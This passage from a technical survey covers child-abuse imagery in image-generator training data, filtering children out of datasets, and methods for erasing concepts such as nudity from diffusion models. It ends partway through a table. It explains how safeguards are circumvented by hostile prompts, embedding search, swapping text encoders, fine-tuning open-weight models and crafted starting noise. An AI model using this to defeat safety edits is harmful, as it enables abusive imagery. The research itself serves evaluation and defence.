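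Models already trained on the old data were a harder problem. An Associated Press story on TRT World reported Stanford's finding that an older version of Stable Diffusion was still "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Stability AI said it had not released that version and hosted only filtered ones. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said that many people had the model on their own computers and "we can't take that back." When LAION reissued its dataset, Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the older Stable Diffusion had remained easy to obtain until that week, when Runway removed it from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

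### Combining two permitted concepts

Before Stanford's report, specialists had assumed that generators produced abuse imagery without being trained on any, by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. The report identified illegal images in the training data as a second possible source. Thiel's group thought these images probably influenced what the models could generate, but nobody has measured how much by training two otherwise identical models, one with the images and one without.

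The main limit of data filtering is that models can combine concepts they learned separately. A model can draw Spider-Man on a camel without having seen such a picture, and in the same way it may still be able to produce new illegal images after training on a dataset cleared of all of them.

The remedy is to remove one of the two concepts as well. Creţu and colleagues start from the United States legal definition, which combines a person under 18 with sexually explicit conduct. If the training data completely lacks either one, the model has nothing to combine. Child-safety organisations such as Thorn recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have promised to follow their recommendations. Mostaque had made much the same point when he told critics of Stable Diffusion 2.0 that none of them could explain why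 a published model should contain both sexual content and pictures of children.

Sexually explicit conduct is hard to define, so a filter for it will either miss some images or remove many harmless ones. "Child" is a clearer category, but filtering out children also removes pictures of families, schools and streets. GLIDE had gone further and trained one model on data without any people. When prompted for people, the model produced none, so direct prompts could not yield harmful images of them, but it had far fewer uses than any commercial generator.

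For many other targets, developers need to keep both parts of the combination. To prevent fake pictures of a politician under arrest, a developer would have to delete every picture of the politician or every picture of an arrest, but journalists and satirists have good reasons to want both. Filtering works best when legitimate users have little use for one of the parts.

### Whether filtering out children prevents abuse imagery

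Creţu and colleagues were the first to evaluate child filtering as a defence. They began by comparing more than 20 ways of detecting children from pictures, captions or both. In a test set of photographs of people, the best method found 93.9 per cent of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35 per cent of those without. In a dataset of two billion images, missing 6 per cent of the pictures of children would leave millions of them behind.

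They then trained image generators with the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.x on two public datasets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on those the filter left, with the same settings and starting values. They trained only the denoiser from scratch, as developers usually do, and used an existing text encoder. The filter removed about 27 per cent of each dataset, but the researchers estimate that it left nearly 10,000 pictures of children in the smaller one and over 500,000 in the larger.

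Testing with abuse imagery would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers tested with pictures of a child wearing glasses instead. Human raters judged whether the pictures showed this. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The researchers reported how many attempts it takes for that chance to reach 95 per cent.

Raters were significantly less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child with glasses, and the people in them looked at least six years older on average. But users still needed only 12 attempts to get such a picture from the model trained on the smaller dataset and 9 from the one trained on the larger, only a few more than with the unfiltered models. Needing 12 attempts means that roughly 22 to 24 per cent of pictures succeed. If 1 per cent did, a user would need 299 attempts.

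The researchers expect filtering to be even less effective for commercial models, which train on far more data. Their results on two datasets are consistent with that prediction but can't confirm it, because the larger dataset contains only pictures with faces, so size isn't the only difference between the two.

They also checked whether filtering damaged neighbouring concepts. The usual measure of overall picture quality hardly changed, but the models drew some individual concepts differently. In both filtered models, mothers looked older. The model trained on the dataset of faces had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because children are the people most often photographed there, and it drew more women as paintings or other stylised images. A filter with fewer false alarms removed some of these effects on one dataset but introduced new ones on the other. OpenAI had found the same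 kind of problem with women in DALL·E 2. In both cases, an average over the whole dataset would have hidden the problem.

Because so many children remained in the filtered data, these results are better evidence about imperfect filters than about combination. To test the effect of a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character. They treated the character as missing from the training data because its games were released in November 2022, after the model was trained. They tried the name and 20 detailed descriptions, each five times, and the model never drew the character.

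This is useful evidence on whether a model can draw a character missing from its training data, a question Cooper and colleagues raised about Mickey Mouse. This model apparently couldn't draw this character, though a hundred failures with descriptions can't exclude a success rate of up to about 3 per cent. A newer model that follows long descriptions more closely might do better. A child is also easier to draw without training examples than Sprigatito, since a model that can draw adults already has most of the necessary abilities.

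So a much better filter might protect a hosted service, where users can do little except write prompts, but it would not protect an open-weight model, which users can fine-tune. When the researchers fine-tuned both the text encoder and the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 generated images showed the character wearing glasses. They also fine-tuned the filtered models from the main experiment on ordinary pictures of children. Afterwards, the filtered model for the larger dataset needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and the filtered model for the smaller dataset needed one more.

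## Erasing a concept from a trained model

A developer can erase a concept from a trained generator without starting again, by changing the model or the way it runs. Some methods need only the concept's name, and the fastest take seconds. Different methods change the denoiser's weights, the matrices that carry words into the denoiser, the text encoder, or the values the network computes while generating an image. The choice of target affects how much else changes and how easily someone can undo the erasure.

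### Fine-tuning the denoiser

The best-known fine-tuning method is ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, designed it to work from a concept's name alone, with no training pictures. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original denoiser and trains a second copy. In each training step, the second copy turns noise into a half-finished picture for a prompt such as "Van Gogh". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt and once without. Training moves the second copy's prompted prediction towards

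target = unprompted − η × (prompted − unprompted)

where η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure, and both predictions on the right come from the frozen copy.

This is classifier-free guidance in reverse. In the earlier example, guidance with w = 7.5 turned an unprompted prediction of 0.2 and a prompted one of 0.5 into 2.45. With η = 1, the new prompted prediction is 0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. Guidance now gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, which pushes the picture away from the concept instead of towards it.

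The calculation assumes that the unprompted prediction stays at 0.2. ESD sets a new target only for the prompted prediction, but training could also shift the unprompted one, because both come from the same network and nothing in the training objective keeps the unprompted one fixed. If it drifted to 0, guidance would give 0 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0) = −0.75, a much weaker push. The drift would also affect every other prompt, since guidance always uses the unprompted prediction.

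Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from the requirement that the edited model produce each image with its original probability divided by P(concept | image)^η, where P(concept | image) is the original model's estimate of how likely the image is to show the concept. For example, two images might start out equally likely, one with a 90 per cent chance of showing the concept and the other with a 10 per cent chance. After the edit, the first would be nine times less likely than the second if η = 1, and 729 times less likely if η = 3.

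The developer also has to choose which layers to train. A version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept. ESD-u changes the denoiser's other layers, which help draw a subject whether or not the prompt mentions it. Erasing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD-u also removed some features of other artists' styles, while ESD-x had little effect on them. The researchers preferred ESD-u for nudity because users can get nude pictures from prompts that don't ask for any.

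On the I2P prompts, the original model produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts and the ESD-u version produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, with its filtered training data, produced 417. A thousand small training updates therefore did better on this test than filtering and retraining. Stronger settings of η removed more nudity but also made ordinary objects harder to recognise:

| η | Reduction in nudity | Fall in recognition accuracy for objects |
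|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 removes about half of the nudity that was left, at nearly five times the cost to other subjects.

ESD worked less evenly on objects. The researchers made ten edited models, each with one kind of object erased, and used a recognition program to check the pictures. On average, the program found the erased object in 12.6 per cent of pictures, down from 78.2 per cent before editing. For churches the figure was still 54.2 per cent. Training had removed the crosses from churches and the ribs from parachutes but left the rest of each object.

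Erasing artists' styles gave clearer results. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. The original model's imitations scored 3.21, slightly higher than works by a similar human artist. After erasure with ESD-x, the model's imitations scored 1.12.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* also claimed that nobody could circumvent ESD's erasure, even with access to the weights. The method gives little support for this claim because it trains the denoiser's response to a prompt, so the concept may remain in the parameters and return for other inputs. Only separate tests can establish whether it does.

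ESD does not specify what the model will draw in place of the concept. An alternative is to steer the model towards a chosen replacement, called an anchor concept. In Kim and Qi's example, the model's prediction for "Van Gogh" is matched to the original model's prediction for "artist". If that prediction were 0.3 in the running example, guidance would give 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, the same result as an ordinary prompt for "artist". Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, call this approach retargeting and ESD's approach repelling. The replacement has to be different enough from the target to hide it but close enough to avoid distorting nearby concepts, and finding one takes trial and error.

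Researchers don't always run ESD in the same way. The original experiments used 1,000 updates, but *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 200, with a step size ten times larger. Two papers that report results for "ESD" may therefore have tested quite different edits.

### Calculating new cross-attention weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, a method that calculates the new weights directly in less than a minute, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the weights through many small updates. UCE changes only the cross-attention matrices that compute keys and values from the text embedding.

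For each concept to erase, with embedding c, the developer chooses a replacement c*. This can be "art" for an artist's name, or the empty prompt for nudity. The developer also lists concepts to keep, with embeddings k. The new matrix W should treat c as the old matrix W₀ treated c*, and should treat each k as before. UCE finds the matrix that minimises the sum of the squared errors,

Σ |Wc − W₀c*|² + Σ |Wk − W₀k|²

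This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, and has an exact solution:

W = (Σ W₀c*cᵀ + Σ W₀kkᵀ) (Σ ccᵀ + Σ kkᵀ)⁻¹

A simplified example with two-number embeddings shows what the formula does. Let the old matrix be the identity, which returns every input unchanged. The developer erases the concept (1, 0) by mapping it to (0, 1), and keeps (0, 1) as it is. The second bracket is then the identity, and the first gives the new matrix:

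| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) now produce (0, 1), as intended. But if a neighbouring concept with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) isn't on the keep list, the new matrix turns it into (0, 1.4), removing the component it shared with the erased concept. The old matrix returned it unchanged.

Adding the neighbour to the keep list helps only partly, because no two-by-two matrix can meet all three requirements. The best compromise turns the neighbour into (0.4, 1), about half as far from its original position as before. But it also turns the erased concept into (0.32, 0.68), so about a third of its old output returns. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so a matrix can meet many more requirements, but the same trade-off arises between concepts with similar embeddings.

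When the two lists contain only a few concepts, the formula's second bracket may have no inverse. Developers therefore add a third term, λ|W − W₀|², which also keeps the new matrix close to the old one. *Empty SPACE* (2026) uses this term in a successor to UCE that repeats the calculation to produce a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

UCE is precise when the prompt names the target. In the same test with ten objects, a recognition program found the erased object in 2.6 per cent of pictures, compared with 12.6 per cent for ESD-u, and other objects remained as recognisable as before. UCE is weaker on concepts that users can get without naming them. It cut nudity by 49 per cent on the I2P prompts, while ESD-u cut it by 64 per cent. In the earlier ESD paper, the reduction on the same prompts was 83 per cent, so results may not be comparable across papers even when they share a benchmark.

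UCE can erase many concepts in one calculation, though only up to a point. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them from Stable Diffusion and put the rest on the keep list. They then tested the edited models on captions of everyday photographs:

| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
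| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

General picture quality held up after 100 artists were erased but collapsed after 500 were. The researchers suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general drawing ability. They tested no number in between, so the limit could be anywhere from 100 to 500.

### Erasing many concepts with separate adapters

Fine-tuning a model to erase one concept after another does cumulative damage. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase artists in sequence, the model deteriorated so much that they trained on a random mixture of the artists' names instead.

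MACE, a method from 2024, trains one low-rank adapter for each concept. Adding 100 adapters directly to a weight matrix would give W₀ + B₁A₁ + … + B₁₀₀A₁₀₀, and every adapter would act on every prompt, so the adapter for Van Gogh would affect pictures of Spider-Man. MACE avoids this by merging the adapters through a calculation similar to UCE's. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it can erase up to 100 concepts at once, but training an adapter for each takes a lot of computation.

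Another difficulty is that editing only the target word may miss part of the concept, because the text encoder computes each word's embedding from its context. In "Spider-Man reading in a café", the embeddings of "reading" and "café" carry some information about Spider-Man. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the MACE paper for the point that a model can rebuild an erased concept from these traces.

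### Choosing individual weights

ESD and UCE choose weights by layer, while SalUn, another method from 2024, chooses them individually to change as little of the model as possible. It measures how strongly the erasure error responds to a small change in each weight, then updates the weights with the strongest effect and freezes the rest.

A weight that matters for the target can also matter for other concepts, so SalUn also trains on examples of what the developer wants the model to keep. Cheng and colleagues tested this with Van Gogh's style as the target and found that the extra training protected only what it covered. The model still got worse at generating other styles and everyday scenes.

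Their own method needs no keep list. For each picture the edited model makes, the frozen original model predicts the noise with and without the concept's name. A large difference means the picture contains a lot of the concept, because the name helps to explain the picture. Training reduces this difference while keeping the edited model as close to the original as possible. Cheng and colleagues show that the closest model without the concept responds to its name as the original responds to no prompt. This corresponds to η = 0 in ESD's formula, so the guided prediction in the running example would be 0.2, neither towards the concept nor away from it. The edit is gentler than ESD's, but a prompt containing only the erased name would produce an arbitrary picture.

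### Training against hard prompts

Users can get around an edit that targets a keyword, so some methods search for prompts that still produce the erased concept and train the model against those too.

AdvUnlearn does this by alternating between searching for text that makes the current model draw the target and updating the weights to erase the target for that text too. Xie and colleagues write that its training error also penalises any change in the model's predictions for a list of retained concepts. The repeated searches slow training, and the training covers only the kinds of prompt they can find.

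*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn's developers tried it on different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got the best protection against hostile prompts by changing the text encoder. A developer can also reuse an edited encoder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, compared seven methods and classed only AdvUnlearn as directly reusable on compatible versions of Stable Diffusion, because the others are tied to one denoiser's weights.

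Other methods combine the search with techniques already described. Receler trains an adapter against hard prompts and is designed to confine the adapter's effect to the target. RECE starts with an edit like UCE's, calculates the embedding that would still produce the target, erases that embedding too, and repeats. STEREO first collects a varied set of hard prompts, then uses all of them in one final erasure.

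*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search for attack prompts, and its training takes only seconds. It pairs prompts such as "a topless woman in garden" with harmless versions such as "a woman in summer dress in garden". A small network called a discriminator learns to tell them apart from their embeddings, while training changes the text encoder so that the discriminator fails. A penalty keeps the harmless prompts' embeddings close to their original values. If the two embeddings become indistinguishable, the unchanged denoiser should produce similar images from both.

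The researchers also prove a limit on how often the concept can appear:

rate with unsafe prompts ≤ rate with harmless prompts + D

D is the largest difference, across a chosen group of classifiers, between how often a classifier flags unsafe embeddings and how often it flags harmless ones. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1 per cent of the time and D is 5 percentage points, unsafe prompts produce it at most 6 per cent of the time.

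The proof is correct but hard to apply. It requires the group to include classifiers that can predict from an embedding how likely the whole denoiser is to generate nudity. TEA's discriminator is much simpler and examines one word or word fragment at a time, so fooling it doesn't establish that D is small. The limit also covers only prompts like those in the unsafe group, and an attacker can look for unusual ones.

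Changing only the text encoder has a more basic weakness in open-weight models. A user of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can replace the edited encoder with OpenAI's original CLIP encoder. Users of a hosted service can't make that swap, so a text-encoder edit there offers protection without slowing image generation.

### Suppression during generation

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene each time the model generates a picture. The simplest is a negative prompt, which replaces the unprompted prediction in the guidance formula with a prediction for the unwanted concept, so that guidance pushes the picture away from that concept at every step. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a separate safety term to guidance for the same purpose. In the ratings of artists' styles, negative prompts scored 2.22 and Safe Latent Diffusion 2.00, so both weakened the imitation less than ESD-x did.

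Xiong and colleagues edit the prompt's embedding before drawing begins. They subtract the target's direction, scaled by how strongly the target seems to be present:

new embedding = old embedding − ρ × (target's embedding − empty prompt's embedding)

The value of ρ (rho) ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the angle between the prompt's embedding and the target's direction. A prompt about bread should have a ρ near 0 and pass through almost unchanged.

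Subtracting several targets separately can remove too much. "Gull" and "sparrow" share bird features, so two subtractions would remove them twice. Xiong and colleagues instead put the names of all detected targets into one phrase and subtract the phrase's direction once. For sensitive uses, a detector can check the finished picture and trigger a stronger correction if the target still appears.

SafeRedir, Liu and colleagues' method, also checks for unsafe content during generation. At each step, a classifier examines the prompt's embedding together with the unfinished picture. If it detects unsafe content, a second network shifts the embeddings of the words responsible. For the prompt "A naked woman sits on a rock by a waterfall", the result keeps the woman, rock and waterfall but adds clothes.

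### Separating concepts with sparse autoencoders

Editing individual neurons is imprecise because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that splits such mixed signals into separate features. It takes x, the list of activations at one place in the denoiser, and converts it into a list of features in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the features:

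features = σ(E(x − b) + b′)

rebuilt x = D × features + b

E and D are matrices that training adjusts, b and b′ are lists of constants, and σ is a function that removes weak or negative values. If training succeeds, many features correspond to something a person can recognise, and a developer can reduce a feature's value before rebuilding the activations.

SAeUron uses this technique while the model generates an image. To find which features belong to a concept, it scores each feature by comparing its activity on prompts that contain the concept with its activity on other prompts. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score. If a feature accounts for 8 per cent of all activity on prompts about nudity and 1 per cent on other prompts, its score is 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07.

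Experiments on SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of Stable Diffusion, show that the autoencoder captures some concepts in a single feature but spreads others over many. Suppressing one feature removed nudity in one example, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches left the church in the picture.

Methods that run during generation slow down every picture. Xiahou and colleagues measured three of them on SDXL-Turbo:

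| Method | Extra time per picture |
|---|---|
| SAFREE, which edits prompt embeddings | 14.4% |
| SAeUron, which edits features | 73.3% |
| TraSCE, which changes the guidance | 125.8% |

At $4 an hour for a processor, the estimated extra cost is about $110 to $960 per million pictures. A commercial service could probably afford that, though users might notice if each picture took more than twice as long. The greater weakness is that anyone with an open-weight model can switch these methods off.

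*Concept Acupuncturist* therefore uses the autoencoder to prepare a permanent edit. The researchers first find the cross-attention block whose features are most strongly linked to the concept. They run prompts through the model once and record what goes into and out of that block. For prompts that contain the concept, they multiply the linked features by negative numbers and calculate a corrected output. Then they train only that block to give the corrected outputs for those prompts and its usual outputs for others. The edited model doesn't need the autoencoder, and it generates images as quickly as before.

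Training a block from recorded inputs also saves computation. ESD must run the denoiser through many steps to obtain each half-finished picture. Xiahou and colleagues avoid those runs and report that this reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by 46.4 per cent.

### Models that draw in a few steps

Stable Diffusion 1.4 typically takes about 50 steps to generate an image, while SDXL-Turbo takes one to four. Xiahou and colleagues found that several older methods, including ESD, worked much less well on SDXL-Turbo. They suspect the small number of steps is partly responsible. An edit that nudges the image in the right direction at each of 50 steps can do so only once in a one-step model.

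Another reason may be that few-step models such as SDXL-Turbo usually run without classifier-free guidance, so nothing amplifies the edited prediction. In the running example, ESD's −0.1 would stay at −0.1 instead of becoming −2.05. Negative prompts work only through guidance, so they have no effect without it.

In one-step generation, *Concept Acupuncturist* raised the rate of successful erasure by an average of 36.34 percentage points over the best competing method across four concepts. The researchers also report gains on SDXL, which needs more steps, and on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These results come from the method's developers. Some competing methods were designed for slower models, so part of the gain reflects how poorly those methods transfer to one-step generation.

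### Flow-based transformer models

Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, all released in 2024, differ from version 1.4 in what the network predicts and in how words reach it. They use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. The velocity gives the direction and speed at which each value in the grid should change on the way between noise and picture. Training mixes an image with noise along a straight line,

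x_t = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

so the correct velocity is noise − image, and generation follows it backwards from t = 1 to t = 0.

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), a study of offensive lettering in generated pictures, calls ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 because of this change. That is true of ESD's original training procedure, but its principle still applies because a flow model can also predict with and without a prompt, and the arithmetic of repelling works equally well on velocities. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a method that applies this principle by training the prompted velocity towards ESD's target, with an added penalty on the picture's attention to the concept's name. It also describes DVE, which needs no training and instead treats the concept as a direction in the predicted velocities and corrects for it during generation.

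The change in attention is harder to work around. Farashah and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX replace cross-attention with joint self-attention, which processes the words and the picture together. A word's embedding changes from layer to layer as it mixes with information from the picture. UCE's formula assumes that a concept has the same embedding c at every layer, which is no longer true after the first joint self-attention layer. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes UCE as suitable for any model with linear cross-attention projections, but many recent models don't have these in their original form.

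Editing the text encoder depends less on the denoiser's design, since every prompt still passes through an encoder. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses several encoders, including CLIP and Google's language model T5, so editing CLIP alone would leave the concept available through T5. Farashah and colleagues applied TEA to Stable Diffusion 3.5 as well as 1.4. They report that, on the newer model, hostile prompts succeeded less often against TEA than against any other method they compared. They also note that few earlier methods had been tried on models of this type, so there were few to compare it with.

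Several newer methods for flow models do not use the fixed target that ESD calculates. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as reward optimisation, in which training reinforces pictures that score well. Developers use similar techniques to fit models to users' preferences. The method needs a program to score whether a picture contains the concept, and any wrong score will train the model towards the wrong pictures.

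Some recent generators are autoregressive models rather than diffusion models. They produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text word by word. They don't predict noise, so ESD's training target doesn't exist for them, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* rules out MACE for the same reason. Their developers can still edit the text encoder or check the output.

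## Testing whether the concept is gone or only suppressed

A developer who has erased churches from a model will usually test it with prompts such as "a photo of a church". If no church appears, the model may have lost the ability to draw one, or it may still be able to but no longer do so in response to the word. The test pictures can look the same in both cases, so researchers use probes, which test for the erased concept by means other than an ordinary prompt.

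### Ordinary and hostile prompts

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared three erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased each of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection that includes airplanes, cats and trucks. For each category they ran 150 ordinary prompts, then hostile versions of the same prompts, which a program had designed to bring the target back. The residual rates were:

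| Model | Ordinary prompts | Hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

ESD and UCE are eight points apart on ordinary prompts and almost 30 points apart on hostile ones, so a method's score on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to its score on hostile ones. Receler, which trains against hard prompts, did equally well on both.

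UCE's design makes such a gap likely. It doesn't change the layers that turn a signal for "truck" into wheels and a cab, so an input that produces a similar signal in another way may still produce a truck.

### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) describe two ways an erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how a prompt steers the model, so the model draws something else. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model less likely to draw the concept under any conditions, including without a prompt.

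Bayes' rule shows where the two differ:

P(picture | "church") = P("church" | picture) × P(picture) / P("church")

The first factor on the right measures how well the word fits the picture, according to the model. The second is the chance that the model draws that picture without a prompt. Avoidance changes only the first factor, while destruction lowers the second.

Suppose the original model draws a church in 2 of every 1,000 unprompted pictures. That rate would stay the same after avoidance and fall to zero after complete destruction. A developer could check this directly, but would need about 1,500 unprompted pictures without a church to rule out the old rate with 95 per cent confidence. Rarer subjects would take far more. Probes need fewer pictures but are less direct.

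Destroying a concept in this sense does not necessarily remove it. A model could become very unlikely to draw churches while its parameters still held some information about them. Lu and colleagues say only that a lower likelihood may amount to complete removal.

### Seven methods compared

Lu and colleagues tested seven existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to find out which description fits them. They used 13 concepts, such as churches and Van Gogh's style, and generated more than 100,000 pictures. Five of the methods are UCE, RECE, STEREO and the two versions of ESD. The other two are Gradient Ascent, which trains the model to make worse predictions for the target concept, and Task Vector, which shifts the weights in a direction meant to make the model forget it.

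Two of the probes used a computer search. One looked for a text embedding that would bring the concept back, and the other for a prompt that a user could type. A classifier then checked the pictures for the erased concept. It also checked how well each edited model could still draw unrelated concepts:

| Method | Target found, embedding search | Target found, prompt search | Unrelated concepts recognised |
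|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Gradient Ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

UCE (4.4 per cent) and STEREO (0.0 per cent) had both seemed to work on ordinary prompts for objects. STEREO held up far better in the embedding search, but the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in just over half of STEREO's pictures, compared with three-quarters of UCE's.

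In general, the methods that best resisted the embedding search also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, though the tradeoff varied. ESD-u had less than half the residual rate of ESD-x and scored only one point lower on unrelated concepts. Task Vector resisted the embedding search as well as STEREO did and scored almost eight points higher on unrelated concepts, but it did worse on the prompt search.

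RECE's rate is 7.2 per cent with typed prompts, so it would look fairly safe to someone who tried only those, but the rate is 58.2 per cent with embeddings. The higher rate matters mainly for open-weight models, because most hosted services accept only text.

Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the target as the erasure became stronger. Images of the target gradually got worse with Gradient Ascent and Task Vector, while with both versions of ESD, various other images replaced it more abruptly. The researchers conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept rather than destroy it. ESD-u doesn't fit clearly into either category, because its result in the embedding search is about halfway between those of UCE and the most destructive methods.

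### Giving the model part of the picture

Some of the probes gave the edited model visual cues. One supplied a picture of the erased concept with the centre missing and had the model fill in the gap. Lu and colleagues report that, for the six methods compared, the classifier recognised the concept in 61.7 to 69.1 per cent of the completed pictures. Task Vector had resisted the embedding search, but the model edited with it still produced recognisable images in this test. The researchers take such results as a sign that the concept remains in the model.

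Another possible explanation is that the classifier, which sees the whole picture, recognises the church from what surrounds the centre. A steeple above a patch of plausible stone still looks like a church. This would explain why UCE and Gradient Ascent are only seven points apart here, when they got 71.2 and 0.6 per cent in the embedding search. To find out how much the model contributed, the researchers would also have to score the pictures with the centre left blank.

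A different visual probe separates the methods much better. The original model carried out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model did the rest. Two further probes kept the ordinary prompt. One added extra random noise during generation, and the other combined the noise with steering by a classifier that had learned to recognise the target in unfinished pictures. The table gives the share of pictures in which the target appeared:

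| Method | Begun by the original model | Extra noise | Extra noise and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 30.7% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 13.0% | 36.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.4% | 11.0% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Gradient Ascent | 1.1% | 2.7% | 4.1% |

In the first column, every method received the same kind of help, but three of them rarely completed the target. Five steps by the original model are evidently not enough to produce a church unless the edited model contributes substantially. RECE did badly on this test even though it had resisted typed prompts. STEREO did well in the first two columns but produced the target in a fifth of the pictures when the researchers combined steering and noise. A developer who relied on any single probe could have ranked the methods quite differently.

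### Starting from noise that already fits a picture

Image-editing tools often take an existing picture and compute starting noise that would lead back to it. Weng and colleagues computed such noise from pictures of the erased category and gave it to edited models. When they had access to the edited model and used an empty prompt, the residual rate was above 90 per cent for methods that don't train against hard prompts. They conclude that these methods disrupt the link between text and image without fully erasing the concept.

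The effect of the prompt supports the part of this conclusion about the link. The supplement to the published version, *M-ErasureBench* (2026), reports that nearly every category returned in more than half of the pictures when the prompt was empty or just "image". The rate fell below half only in a few cases where the prompt named the erased category, such as deer and horses. So the word "horse" made horses less likely, as one would expect if the edit acts mainly through the word.

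It is less clear that a high rate shows what the model has retained, because starting noise of this kind preserves information about the concept, as Weng and colleagues note. The noise is a grid the same size as the compressed picture, so it can hold the entire picture.

In an extreme case, a useless denoiser always predicts zero noise. If the sampling procedure adds no randomness, each step only rescales the grid. Starting from a very faint copy of any picture would then produce that picture at full strength, even though the network had learned nothing.

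*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), by Matan Rusanovsky and colleagues, partly answers this objection. It also finds starting grids from which edited models produce high-quality pictures of erased concepts, and reports many such grids for every picture. The researchers then checked how likely these grids were as random noise, and found that the likelihoods overlapped with those of grids that lead to pictures of other things.

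That rules out the faint copy, because its numbers are far too small for random noise. But a likelihood test can still miss a hidden pattern. Generators draw each number in the starting grid from a normal distribution with variance 1, so the grid's likelihood depends only on the sum of the squares of its numbers. For the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's grid, that sum is typically within a few hundred of 16,384. A grid with a trace of a church in it can have the same sum, and therefore the same likelihood, as one without.

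The existence of suitable noise grids also doesn't show how often a user would get one by chance. An ordinary test with random seeds measures that frequency. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* suggests that fully erasing a concept's information may be intractable. But if a model that had never seen the concept could also reproduce the pictures from well-chosen noise, the result would instead mean that no model can pass this test.

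Whatever explains its results, the probe still matters for services that let customers edit uploaded pictures. Weng and colleagues propose a defence called IRECE, which locates the target in the unfinished picture and replaces that region with fresh noise. It reduced the residual rate by up to 40 per cent in the hardest setting. However, IRECE locates the target using the original model's attention maps, so the operator has to keep that model, which still contains the concept that was meant to be erased.

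### Giving the model an internal signal

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used a probe that supplies much less information than a starting grid, which is specific to one picture. They compared the original model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. They used sparse autoencoders to reduce the difference to about 30 features, then added that fixed pattern to the edited model's activity as it generated an image, without changing the weights or prompts. As a control, they added a random pattern of matching size.

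The probe is useful as a test but has little use as an attack, because it requires the original model, which can already generate the target.

The researchers combined six erasure methods with 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 67 of the 78 combinations, they found enough prompts on which the original model drew the target and the edited model did not. The figures below give the share of test pictures in which a detector found the target again, for three of the methods:

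| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
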